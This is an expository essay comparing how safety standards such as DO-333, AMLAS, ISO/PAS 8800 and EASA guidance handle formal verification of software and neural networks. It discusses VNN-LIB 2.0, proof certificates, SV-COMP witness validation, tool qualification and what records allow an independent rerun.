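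DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis, and covers theorem proving, model checking (an automated search through a system's possible states) and abstract interpretation (which computes an estimate that includes all of a program's possible behaviours). It does not select a product, and naming one would also have given its supplier a captive market. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists two companies that sold verification tools, Praxis and AdaCore, among the drafting group's members, alongside Airbus, Eurocopter and Rockwell Collins.

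One objective is that the executable program complies with its low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to implement directly. For example, the steering system might have a small function that takes a sensor reading r and returns −1 if r < −1, 1 if r > 1, and r otherwise. The low-level requirement is that the result always lies in [−1, 1].

A tester might run the executable with r equal to −40, −1, 0.3, 1 and 1.2. All five results are correct, and the tests exercise both outcomes of both decisions. To replace these tests with a proof, the developer writes the requirement as a formula and uses a tool to prove it for every value r can take. A tool that models computer arithmetic exactly will find a counterexample in "not a number", a special floating-point value that dividing zero by zero can produce. Both comparisons are false for that value, so the function passes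 it on unchanged. A careful tester would also include this case, since DO-178C calls for tests with abnormal inputs, but the proof fails until somebody deals with it.

The developer can correct the function, or assume that r is always a number and prove that all code that calls it respects this assumption. DO-333 then requires evidence on several points that testing would have covered differently.

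| What the assessor needs to know | With tests | With a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the check match the requirement? | Review of test cases and expected results | Review of the formula and its assumptions |
| Did the check cover enough? | Measurement of how much of the code the tests exercised | Proof for all inputs, with checks for missing requirements, unintended data flows and dead code |
| Does the result apply to the executable? | The tests run the executable | Analysis of the executable, or evidence that compiling the source code preserves the property |
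| Is the method reliable? | Review of test procedures and results | Justification that the method is sound and suits the problem |

If nobody checks a tool's output independently, the developer has to qualify the tool by showing that others can rely on its output for the stated use. Tests on the target computer remain necessary, because a proof about code does not show that the program works with the actual hardware. Formal verification is practical within those limits. Airbus engineers replaced unit tests with proofs for part of the A380's software.

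In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to one example, a dual-channel flight guidance system. They focused on the evidence each method could supply for DO-178C's verification objectives and did not attempt a complete certification. A company can also use a formal tool for a task other than testing. A 2019 Collins Aerospace presentation describes a plan to use CBMC, a model checker for C programs, to automate the review of generated code for aircraft health monitoring.

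*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* examined existing tools extensively, identified obstacles to qualifying them and proposed ways around them. A drawback of leaving the choice open is that developers who choose different tools have to overcome these obstacles separately, whereas a single prescribed tool would let them share much of the work.

### What AMLAS leaves to the developer

DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace code back to requirements, an assumption that fails for the learned parameters of a neural network. AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine learning in autonomous systems, also leaves the choice of method open but adapts this approach to learned components. Model verification, the fifth of its six stages, has four inputs: the safety requirements for the learned component, the trained model, a set of verification data, and a template for the safety argument.

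The stage has two activities. In the first, a team checks the model against each requirement and records the results. The team also logs its verification strategy and the steps it took to hide the verification data from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to those examples. In the second, the team uses this evidence to complete the argument template.

Hawkins and colleagues require at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, either testing or formal verification. The argument diagram marks this choice "at-least-1", so the developer can use either or both, and can add other approaches. A team that uses formal verification has to explain why the formal property adequately represents the original requirement in the operating environment and show that the formal model is valid, but the guidance leaves the remaining decisions open.

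| Decision | What AMLAS requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of evidence | A justification of the approach | Tests, proof or a combination |
| Independence | Enough separation from development, in proportion to criticality | Whether to separate only the data, or also the people or organisations |
| Formal property | A justification that it represents the requirement | The formula, the input range and any distance δ |
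| Proof method | A log listing the techniques and the reasons for them | The technique, program, version and settings |
| Formal model | A claim that it represents the network and its environment | The whole argument for that claim |

Leaving the choice of property open is defensible because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, a mathematically correct result may mean little to the person deploying the system. A proof that an image classifier's decision stays the same under any change of less than 0.06 in the pixel values is little evidence that the classifier works in rain. Prescribing a universal value of δ, the limit on the change, would not help, because a sensible limit for a camera would make no sense for a steering angle.

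The last row is harder to defend. A proof applies to the vehicle only if the formal model represents the network and its environment, and the guidance explicitly leaves that claim undeveloped. The steering network's developer would have to justify the assumptions about the sensor and the installed network without a template. An open framework also does not prevent box-ticking by itself. A developer could paste the same paragraph into the justification for every system, and AMLAS has no numerical threshold that an assessor could use to reject it.

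### Standards for neural networks and road vehicles

ISO/IEC (2023), the 24029-2 standard on neural network robustness, defines more of the vocabulary. It describes four properties, each with its own criterion, and uses "domain" to mean the set of inputs over which a property should hold. Stability concerns whether the output stays the same as the inputs vary over the domain, and sensitivity concerns how much it changes. Relevance concerns how much individual inputs affect the output, and reachability concerns whether a system controlled by the network can enter a given set of states. The standard also discusses the kinds of neural network that formal methods can handle. It leaves the developer to choose the domain and the acceptable amount of variation, so two developers can both report stability while using different domains and limits.

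UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists topics the case has to address. The topics range from mandatory to recommended, and a developer can leave out a highly recommended one by recording a reason. This makes omissions visible, as do the tables in IEC 61508, which grade techniques instead of topics. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety and requires no particular verification tool.

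ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifies a safety lifecycle for AI in road vehicles but leaves developers to decide which verification methods suit their safety requirements. A carmaker could follow it while using proof for a small controller and relying mainly on tests for a camera system. In this lifecycle, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data, verify it, monitor it in use and build an assurance argument. The document also covers confidence in the tools and software frameworks used for AI development, so developers cannot simply assume that a verifier's output is correct.

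### EASA's draft rules and ED-324

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for AI in aircraft and other parts of aviation. Its main technical text so far is a concept paper, whose second issue covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. It sets out a W-shaped development process, which adds phases for training and verifying a model to the traditional V-shaped sequence of design and verification. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the concept paper's objectives require quantified limits on how performance can differ on new data, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that behaviour is stable and robust throughout the operating domain. EASA sets these demanding goals without saying which tools applicants should use to meet them.

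EASA has since proposed a third issue and took comments on it until 12 August 2026. A separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn the general approach into regulatory material that responds to the EU AI Act. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It contains detailed specifications, guidance and acceptable means of compliance, which in European aviation law are recognised ways to meet a rule, though an applicant may propose others. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the generic framework to particular areas of aviation.

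The joint committee's main standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, is meant to give industry a more detailed process for developing and assuring systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), posted in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's work list gave a target date of June 2027 for the standard's supporting information and for a report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

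Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft process shows that the process could specify a lot without naming a verifier. The developer first uses the requirements to define the operating domain and the data. After training, they examine how the model generalises to new inputs, whether it is stable under small disturbances, and how it behaves near the edge of the operating domain. Later steps check that the implementation preserves the trained model's properties and works on the target hardware. A developer could use formal verification for some of these checks and tests for the rest.

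### What ForMuLA found

EASA has studied formal methods closely enough that it could have named some in its rules. In April 2023, it and Collins Aerospace completed a joint project called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"). EASA's summary of the results, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, states that the report "does not recommend specific methods or tools".

The project's example was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not directly change how an aircraft flies. The engineers examined three properties. Stability requires that a small disturbance in the inputs not greatly change the estimate. Robustness, as Cofer defines it, concerns inputs near the boundary of the operating domain. Monotonicity reflects the engineering expectation that signs of greater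 wear should not lengthen the predicted life.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced each global property of the network, which should hold for all inputs, with local properties around the points in the test dataset. They wrote these as linear constraints for an existing verifier, then used abstract interpretation to prove the properties they could and simulation to search for counterexamples to the rest. Their numerical results supported the approach, but proofs for the neighbourhoods of test points do not cover the inputs between them. They left it to future work to calculate how closely the local properties approximate the global ones.

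In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) presented the estimator as a verification problem for other researchers, and Collins also entered it in the annual competition. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the competition version disturbs between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, and shifts inputs by 5% to 20% for the monotonicity checks. It also includes if-then properties, whose difficulty depends on the width of the input ranges. The number of disturbed inputs matters because a verifier may have to split their ranges. Cutting each range once produces 4 pieces with two inputs and 65,536 with sixteen. Good tools avoid most of these cuts, but this growth explains why a method that handles a few disturbed sensors can fail on an image with thousands of pixels.

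ForMuLA assessed how the methods scale. EASA's summary concludes that the tools need further development in scalability and applicability, and calls for more research on models with many inputs. This is a good reason not to mandate formal verification for every learned component in aviation. It is a weaker reason not to mandate it for small networks, where the project showed that the methods work on an industrial example.

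The project also mapped methods to the concept paper's objectives. Formal methods could help provide evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, while statistical techniques supported the work, including checks on data quality. EASA said the project had identified some formal approaches as "efficient means of compliance" for certification objectives, which encourages their use while leaving other methods available. Collins had an interest in this result, since Cofer's slides list positioning the company as a technology leader among the project's aims.

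Developers still wanted more direction than a set of objectives. EASA managed a further two-year project, MLEAP, carried out by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* says the project aimed to recommend methods and tools for meeting the requirements on learned components. An open framework may therefore need substantial published advice before developers can choose their methods well.

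### The objection that compliant cases may not be comparable

Critics of open frameworks object that two developers can comply and still produce evidence that nobody can compare. Suppose two developers apply AMLAS to the steering network. The first tests it on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from recorded drives and finds no violation of the limit. If each input had probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that violations occur on fewer than 0.03% of inputs.

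The second developer proves the limit for x in [−0.5, 0.5] and has records showing that x stays in that range 95% of the time. The proof rules out violations in that range but not on the other 5% of inputs. For ordinary driving, the tests give the tighter limit on the violation rate. On unfamiliar roads that limit may no longer apply, while the proof still holds whenever x is in its range. Each developer can write the required justifications, one arguing that the recorded drives are typical and the other that large drifts are rare. AMLAS has no rule for deciding which case is stronger.

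Inconsistent terms can add to the confusion. Cofer uses "stability" for the response to small disturbances around training points, and reserves "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operating domain. In the competition entry, Collins uses "robustness" for the response to disturbances around a given point. An assessor who received one report on "stability" and another on "robustness" from the same company might be looking at the same property.

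Defenders reply that the assessor's judgement closes the gap. An assessor can ask the first developer to test extreme inputs and the second to extend the proof, and can reject either case if the answer is poor. In aviation, this discussion can start early because a DO-178C applicant submits a plan for meeting the objectives. That reduces the risk of a late, expensive demand for proof like the one at Sizewell B.

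The reply is persuasive for a single system, but less so when a regulator has to treat many developers consistently, because two assessors may draw the line in different places. Published guidance gives them limited help. NASA (2024) lists kinds of evidence it considers relevant and necessary for learned components in aircraft, but assessors still have to decide how much of each is enough. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

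The assessor's judgement also depends on what the developer wrote down. AMLAS calls for a log of the techniques used and the reasons for using them, but its description of the log does not mention the verifier's version, settings or time limit. An assessor who doubts the second developer's proof may therefore be unable to rerun it.

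## The case for standardising the evidence instead of the tool

A framework can leave the choice of verifier to the developer and still require results that others can check. It would then specify the file formats for the network and the property, the form of the proof, and the details the developer must record. Assessors would need to understand one kind of evidence instead of every tool that might produce it. This would also fill the gap in AMLAS's log of techniques, because an assessor who doubted a proof could check it.

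The approach also deals with the worry that developers might run several verifiers and submit whichever result they like. If every proof has to pass the same independent checker, a false one should fail however many verifiers the developer tried. The assessor has to trust the checker, which can be a much smaller program than a verifier.

### ONNX and VNN-LIB

An ONNX file stores a network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication and addition, and the learned parameters. The property to be verified goes in a separate VNN-LIB file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes this separation as deliberate. It lets a verifier work directly on the file that the deployed system will run, instead of on a translation of it.

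Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB is widely used, but Roy and colleagues identify four serious faults in it. It had no formal grammar, so tools adopted incompatible variants. It assumed a single network with one input and one output. Users could not specify the number type for verification, although networks run in floating-point arithmetic and many verifiers treat them as functions of real numbers. It also lacked an exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem, so nobody could prove a verifier correct with respect to the language.

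For the small steering network, whose output must not exceed 1.5 for any input from −1 to 1, a specification in version 2.0 could look like this:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network steering
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The declaration introduces a network with one input and one output, both 32-bit floating-point numbers. The three assertions describe a counterexample, which is an input in the permitted range with an output above the limit. If a verifier reports that no input satisfies all three, it has proved the property. If the last line used ">=" instead, the same result would prove the slightly stronger claim that y is always strictly below 1.5.

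If the developer replaces "float32" with "real", the verifier is allowed to treat the network as a function of real numbers, and the file records that the developer accepted a possible rounding error. Roy and colleagues added this option to avoid excluding the many existing tools that work this way. On the small network the choice makes no difference, because one of the two hidden units is always zero and the sum involves no rounding.

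Version 2.0 can also express properties that compare two runs of a network. Suppose the developer wants to prove that equal drifts to the left and right produce equal corrections. The file declares a second copy of the network, asserts that its input is the negative of the first input, and asserts that the two outputs differ. With version 1.0, engineers had to merge the two copies into one ONNX file and verify that file instead of the one in the vehicle.

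The language can only express queries about whether some input satisfies a set of comparisons built from addition, subtraction and multiplication. It cannot express probabilities, so a developer cannot state that violations should occur on fewer than 0.03% of inputs. It also cannot express the differential equations that describe how a vehicle moves, and it has no field for units or the physical meaning of x. Roy and colleagues report proposals to add both a standard format for proof certificates and support for derivatives of networks, which would help with limits on how sharply a correction may change.

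Even so, a shared format makes some differences between deployments easy to see. The developers of vehicles A and B stated different input ranges. If both submit VNN-LIB files, an assessor can compare the files line by line and find the narrower range in seconds. The assessor cannot tell from the files whether x stands for the same physical drift on both vehicles.

ONNX has no exact mathematical definition. A working group formed in 2024 to define one for a subset of the format intended for safety-related uses, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues work around this by listing the few things VNN-LIB needs from any network format, such as its number types and the function each model computes, and defining VNN-LIB in terms of that list. When ONNX changes, only the entries on the list have to change. They also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a proof assistant,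 to check that it is consistent. Their approach makes the VNN-LIB part of a claim precise, but the meaning of each operation in the network file still depends on ONNX's informal documentation.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, along with libraries that read and check the files in C++, Python, Julia and Agda. By May 2026, according to Roy and colleagues, the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to supporting it, and VNN-COMP was due to use version 2.0 benchmarks that year. However, a tool may support only part of the standard. It reports the kinds of query it accepts through the standard's command-line interface, and may decline those with more than one network. A framework that required VNN-LIB 2.0 would therefore need to specify which parts a verifier must handle.

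### How a proof certificate works

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues describe how the VNN-COMP organisers did this in 2025. Some tools' counterexample files omitted the outputs or listed ones that differed from what the network produced, so the organisers discarded all the listed outputs and recomputed them from the inputs with onnxruntime, a program for running ONNX networks.

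A "verified" result is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs. A proof certificate is a record of the proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For the small network, the certificate can be the pair of linear bounds from the worked example:

h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2

h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2

The checker needs four steps.

1. It reads the network and the property, and confirms that x lies in [−1, 1] and that y = h1 + h2.
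2. It confirms that neither line ever falls below its hidden unit. The graph of a ReLU only bends upwards, so comparing the two ends of the range is enough. At x = −1, h1 and its line are both 0, and at x = 1 they are both 1. The comparison for h2 is the mirror image.
3. It adds the two bounds. The x terms cancel, leaving y ≤ 1.
4. It compares 1 with the limit of 1.5 and accepts the proof.

The check does not depend on how the verifier found the lines. If a bug had produced the false bound h1 ≤ x/2, the second step would have exposed it, because at x = 1 the line gives 0.5 while h1 is 1.

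Certificates for larger networks generalise this addition. The verifier lists linear inequalities that any counterexample would have to satisfy and gives each one a non-negative multiplier. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results. If the resulting inequality cannot hold, no counterexample exists.

| Condition that a counterexample must meet | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
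|---|---|---|
| 2h1 − x ≤ 1 | Bound on h1 | ½ |
| 2h2 + x ≤ 1 | Bound on h2 | ½ |
| y − h1 − h2 ≤ 0 | Definition of y | 1 |
| −y ≤ −1.5 | Output above the limit | 1 |

On the left-hand side everything cancels. The right-hand side adds up to ½ + ½ + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The sum is therefore 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. In general, if the conditions are Az ≤ b, where z lists the network's variables, the multipliers w have to satisfy

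w ≥ 0, wᵀA = 0, wᵀb < 0

Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the conditions have no solution. A verifier that solves these linear problems can construct the multipliers as it works.

A ReLU is not linear over its whole range, so a verifier may have to split the problem into cases where a given unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the resulting certificate as a tree that replicates the verifier's search, with a set of multipliers at every leaf.

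If the verifier splits the small network at x = 0, the tree has two leaves. On the leaf where x ≤ 0, h1 is 0 and h2 is −x, so a counterexample would have to meet five conditions:

- −x ≤ 1
- h1 ≤ 0
- h2 + x ≤ 0
- y − h1 − h2 ≤ 0
- −y ≤ −1.5

With every multiplier equal to 1, the sum is again 0 ≤ −0.5. The leaf where x ≥ 0 works the same way with h1 and h2 exchanged. The checker must also confirm that the two leaves together cover every possible x, because the proof would not apply to any x they left out.

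A certificate can also contain lemmas, which are intermediate bounds that the verifier derived and used later. Each lemma comes with its own multipliers and a rule about the ReLU. For example, if the multipliers show that the input to a ReLU is at most 0, the checker can use the rule to conclude that the output is also at most 0.

Certificates still need standard formats. A checker that misreads the network file will accept a correct proof about a different network, so the checker and the verifier have to interpret ONNX and VNN-LIB identically.

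### Marabou and the limits of today's certificates

Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splitting, can produce certificates of this kind. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are complex programs optimised for speed, so proving one correct is usually infeasible. With certificates, only the checker has to be proved correct, and it is simple enough to make that feasible.

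Marabou has a built-in checker, but an assessor might reasonably want an independent one. The built-in version is also C++ code that nobody has proved correct, and it uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have since written another version in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover, so they could prove properties of the checker itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first certified checker for neural network verification as an application of Farkas' lemma together with a tree that reflects Marabou's search.

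Exact arithmetic makes a checker slower, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* suggests implementing one checking algorithm in several languages to explore the trade-off between speed and precision. A developer could use a fast version during design and a precise one for the final submission.

Certificates can be large. If a verifier had to split 20 units in every combination, the tree would have more than a million leaves, each with its own multipliers. Many of the facts a verifier derives are irrelevant to the final proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* presents algorithms that trace which facts the proof depends on and delete the rest. Across several benchmarks, the best of them reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The extra time is worthwhile for an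 assessor, because the developer spends it once and everyone who checks the proof benefits. But these savings are relative, so they do not establish that certificates for large networks are small enough to handle.

Another way to shorten a proof is to reason about a simpler network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), presented as work in progress, proposes a certificate in two parts. The first proves the property for a smaller, approximate network. The second proves that the approximation covers everything the original network can do, so the property holds for the original too. Marabou produces the proofs, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, builds the approximation. The method fills a gap, since existing proof-producing tools do not support this kind of simplification, but it saves effort only when the second part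 takes little computation to prove.

These gaps matter if a framework is to leave the choice of tool open. Marabou's proof production covers several activation functions made of straight segments, such as the ReLU, but many networks use smooth ones. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls for more verifiers to support certified checking, and warns that newer tools which give probabilistic guarantees will soon face the same lack of certificates. Marabou was not among the seven tools ranked at VNN-COMP in 2025. Requiring certificates now would push developers towards a few tools, and possibly away from the fastest. This would repeat what Chapman believed had happened with ITSEC, where a neutral requirement left only one practical language.

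A more workable rule would require a certificate wherever the chosen tool can produce one, and some other justification elsewhere.

### Witnesses in software verification

Researchers who verify ordinary programs have used independent checks on a much larger scale. The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), which tests tools on C and Java programs, introduced witness validation in 2015. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, by Beyer and Strejček, describes how validation worked in 2026, when the main set of C programs contained 36,402 verification tasks.

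A verifier returns "true" or "false" for each task and, in most categories, must supply a witness in a standard format. A violation witness describes how the program goes wrong. A correctness witness typically contains invariants, which are facts that hold every time the program reaches a certain point. For a loop that counts i from 0 to 10, a useful invariant is that i lies between 0 and 10. The organisers check that the witness is well formed, then run other programs, called validators, which try to confirm or refute it. If the rules require a witness and no validator confirms it, the verifier earns no points, even if its answer is right.

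A correctness witness contains less than a Marabou certificate. It gives the validator the key facts, but the validator still has to prove that they hold and that they imply the property. In 2026, the organisers cut the time limit for validating these witnesses from 15 minutes of processor time to 5 to encourage more helpful witnesses, while verifiers kept their limit of 15.

Validators failed to confirm many correct answers. ESBMC-kind, the runner-up in the largest category of C programs, earned points on 7,273 tasks there and gave another 2,456 correct answers that no validator confirmed, about a quarter of its correct answers. For CPAchecker, the winner, the share was about 4%. An unconfirmed answer may reflect a weak witness, a weak validator or too little time, so a framework that rejected every unconfirmed result would reject many correct ones.

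Witnesses also do not cover everything yet. In 2026 the competition had no correctness witnesses for C programs in its memory safety categories, and none for its categories on arrays and floating-point numbers. Verifiers could earn full points in these categories by answering "true" without a witness. Much of the software in vehicles and aircraft uses arrays and floating-point numbers, so this is a serious gap for safety evidence.

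Validators make mistakes too. MetaVal, the best validator of correctness witnesses in the largest category, solved 38,102 validation tasks but wrongly confirmed 17 witnesses. Beyer and Strejček caution that such counts are not completely objective, because the organisers usually do not know whether a witness is correct. They decide by a vote of the validators, which requires at least two answers and at least 75% agreement among them.

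The competition can detect false proofs without relying on a validator, because it knows the right answer to each verification task. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C, produced three false proofs. An assessor of a real system has no list of right answers, so the validator and its independence from the verifier matter more there. Several tools, including UAutomizer and CPAchecker, take part in the competition as both verifiers and validators, and the rules accept confirmation from any validator. A safety framework could reasonably require that the checker come from a different team. The French rules for Coq similarly give the evaluator a separate checking program.

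The computing time was considerable but manageable. One complete run of all the verifiers used nine years of processor time, and validating the witnesses used another eight. The organisers added much of the validation time by running every suitable validator on every witness, whereas an assessor might need only one.

SV-COMP suggests that a community can agree on a format for evidence while its tools continue to compete, but that the process is slow. Eleven years after validation began, the competition was still replacing its original witness format, and the newest features had too little tool support for the organisers to use them.

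### Tool qualification as an alternative

A developer can qualify a tool in advance so that the assessor can accept its results without checking each one. Running the tool in a fixed configuration is not enough to qualify it. Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that fixed versions, inputs and settings make a tool's output repeatable but do not validate the tool, and that validation evidence alone does not amount to formal qualification.

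In aviation, DO-330 covers tool qualification. Tan explains that the level of qualification depends on the tool's potential impact on the software life cycle and on the level of the software it supports. There are five levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. DO-178C assigns them according to the table below, where Level A software is the most critical.

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
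|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It automates a check, and the developer relies on it to drop other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It automates a check and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose the small network were Level A software that steered an aircraft on the ground, and the authority applied these rules to it. The verifier produces none of the aircraft's software, so the top row does not apply. If the developer uses the proof only in place of the check that the tool automates, TQL-5 is enough. The developer then has to show, mainly by testing, that the tool meets its operational requirements in the environment where they use it. If they also rely on the proof to drop separate tests with abnormal inputs, the tool needs TQL-4, which also requires evidence of how the supplier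 specified and developed the tool.

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, bases a tool's confidence level on two ratings. The first, tool impact, is TI2 if a faulty tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it could do neither. The second, tool error detection, ranges from TD1, when the developer can be highly confident of preventing or catching the tool's errors, to TD3, when confidence is low.

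| Tool impact | Tool error detection | Tool confidence level | Qualification needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Yes |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes, with the strictest choice of methods |

A neural network verifier is rated TI2 because a false "verified" could hide a dangerous fault. If the proof is the only evidence for the steering limit, nothing else is likely to reveal the mistake, so the verifier is also rated TD3, which puts it at TCL3. For the most safety-critical functions, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or using one developed under a safety standard.

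This result changes if an independent certificate checker examines every proof. The developer can then argue for TD1, which lowers the verifier to TCL1 and removes the need to qualify it. The checker has a similar effect under DO-178C, which calls for qualification only when the tool's output is not verified. Under both standards, the developer still has to justify relying on the checker, but the checker is smaller than the verifier, changes less often, and may itself have been proved correct.

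Without a checker, today's verifiers would be difficult to qualify. Qualification applies to a particular version and configuration, but competitive verifiers gain major new components every year. The descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected from the VNN-COMP teams show other obstacles. α,β-CROWN depends on PyTorch and CUDA, two large packages its developers do not control. For some problems it also depends on a commercial optimiser. The team behind NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, adapts its approach to each benchmark, so evidence from one configuration may not apply to the next. NeuralSAT needs no such tuning, so it would be easier to qualify in this respect.

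Validation also requires test problems with known answers. Kaulen and colleagues note that the correct answer to a competition problem is generally not known in advance. A tester can build small problems like the steering network and solve them by hand, but success on those is little evidence that a tool will be correct on a network with millions of parameters. Most of these tools also began as university research projects, whose developers had no reason to write the requirements and test records that an aviation assessor would expect.

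Unlike certificates, qualification can cover every result a tool produces, including results for networks with smooth activation functions. A framework could therefore accept either a checked certificate or a qualified verifier. Developers could then choose their own tool, and each "verified" result would still have some justification beyond the tool's own output.

### The minimum record for an independent rerun

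Whichever method the developer chooses, an independent team needs a record with enough information to repeat the work. The competition organisers have already worked out most of what that record should contain.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A hash of the ONNX file, and the ONNX version | It identifies exactly which network the tool analysed |
| Property | The VNN-LIB file and its version | It contains the input range and the limit |
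| Tool | The exact version, and the method that produced each result | Versions and methods differ in strength and in what they guarantee |
| Settings | All parameters, including any random seed | They can change "verified" to "unknown" |
| Time limit | The limit for each property | A search that stops early may return "unknown" |
| Hardware | Processor, graphics card and memory | They determine how far the search gets within the limit |
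| Numerical precision | The number format, and how the tool handles rounding | Rounding can make a reported bound slightly wrong |
| Results | The number verified, violated and unknown, including discarded runs | A list of successes alone can mislead |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The hash is essential here because a VNN-LIB file does not identify the network it applies to. Roy and colleagues designed it this way so developers could revise a network without rewriting its properties. The specification for the steering network would fit any network with one input and one output, so a developer could retrain the network, keep the old specification and proof result, and submit files that appear to belong together. Roy and colleagues also note that people sometimes do not record the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions,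 although both affect what a property means.

The method belongs in the record because a single tool can offer different kinds of guarantee. NNV's 2025 entry included a method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. If the record contained only "NNV: verified", an assessor could mistake a high probability for a proof. Numerical precision also varies. α,β-CROWN can run with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while PyRAT's developers at the French research institute CEA-List say their verifier accounts for floating-point rounding in its bounds.

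A tool's settings can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines, but with parameters that the tools' developers had supplied. A list of settings may still omit a library or a default value. The *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a more dependable practice from a competition for systems that combine software with continuous motion. Each team submits scripts that run its tool and a Dockerfile, a recipe for building the complete software environment. The organisers then run all the tools on the same hardware.

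An independent team also needs permission to use the software. SV-COMP accepts only publicly available tools whose licences let anybody reproduce and evaluate the results, and its organisers deposit the tools, tasks, witnesses and results in a permanent public archive. VNN-COMP allows tools that depend on commercial licences. A safety framework could adopt SV-COMP's stricter rule, or let developers use commercial verifiers if they give the assessor access.

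The share of unknown results matters as much as the proofs. Suppose two developers each try to prove local robustness around 1,000 test points, and both obtain 930 proofs and 70 unknowns. One reports all 1,000 results, while the other omits the unknowns and reports 930 proofs out of 930. Their evidence is equally strong, but the second report looks perfect. To prevent this, a framework could require developers to register the properties they will check before running the verifier.

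A certificate makes much of the record unnecessary for checking a "verified" result. The assessor needs the network, the property, the certificate and a trusted checker, but not the verifier, its licences or a matching graphics card. The full record is still needed for "unknown" results and for proofs from tools that produce no certificate. Without a certificate, an assessor with a slower computer may get "unknown" where the developer got "verified". That does not show that the developer was wrong, but the assessor cannot confirm the proof without more time or better hardware.

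## The case that formal verification can support only part of a safety claim

An independent checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the proved property is the one that matters for safety. Some researchers think this limits formal verification so severely that the choice of tool is secondary. Many of the properties people most want from advanced AI systems, such as never helping anyone make a biological weapon, cannot yet be written in a form a verifier can read.

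Andrew Dickson makes this case at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). The essay responds to two proposals that rely on proof for much more than DO-178C or AMLAS does.

### What the guaranteed safe AI programme proposes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

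For the steering network, verification stopped at the output, which never exceeds 1.5. A proof in this style would cover what happens next, for instance that the vehicle stays in its lane. The world model would have to describe tyres, road surfaces, wind and other drivers. The guarantee could be a limit on risk instead of an absolute promise. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme built on these ideas, gives the example of a bound on harm compared with doing nothing, which one could write as

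P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε

Both probabilities come from the world model, so the bound is only as reliable as the model.

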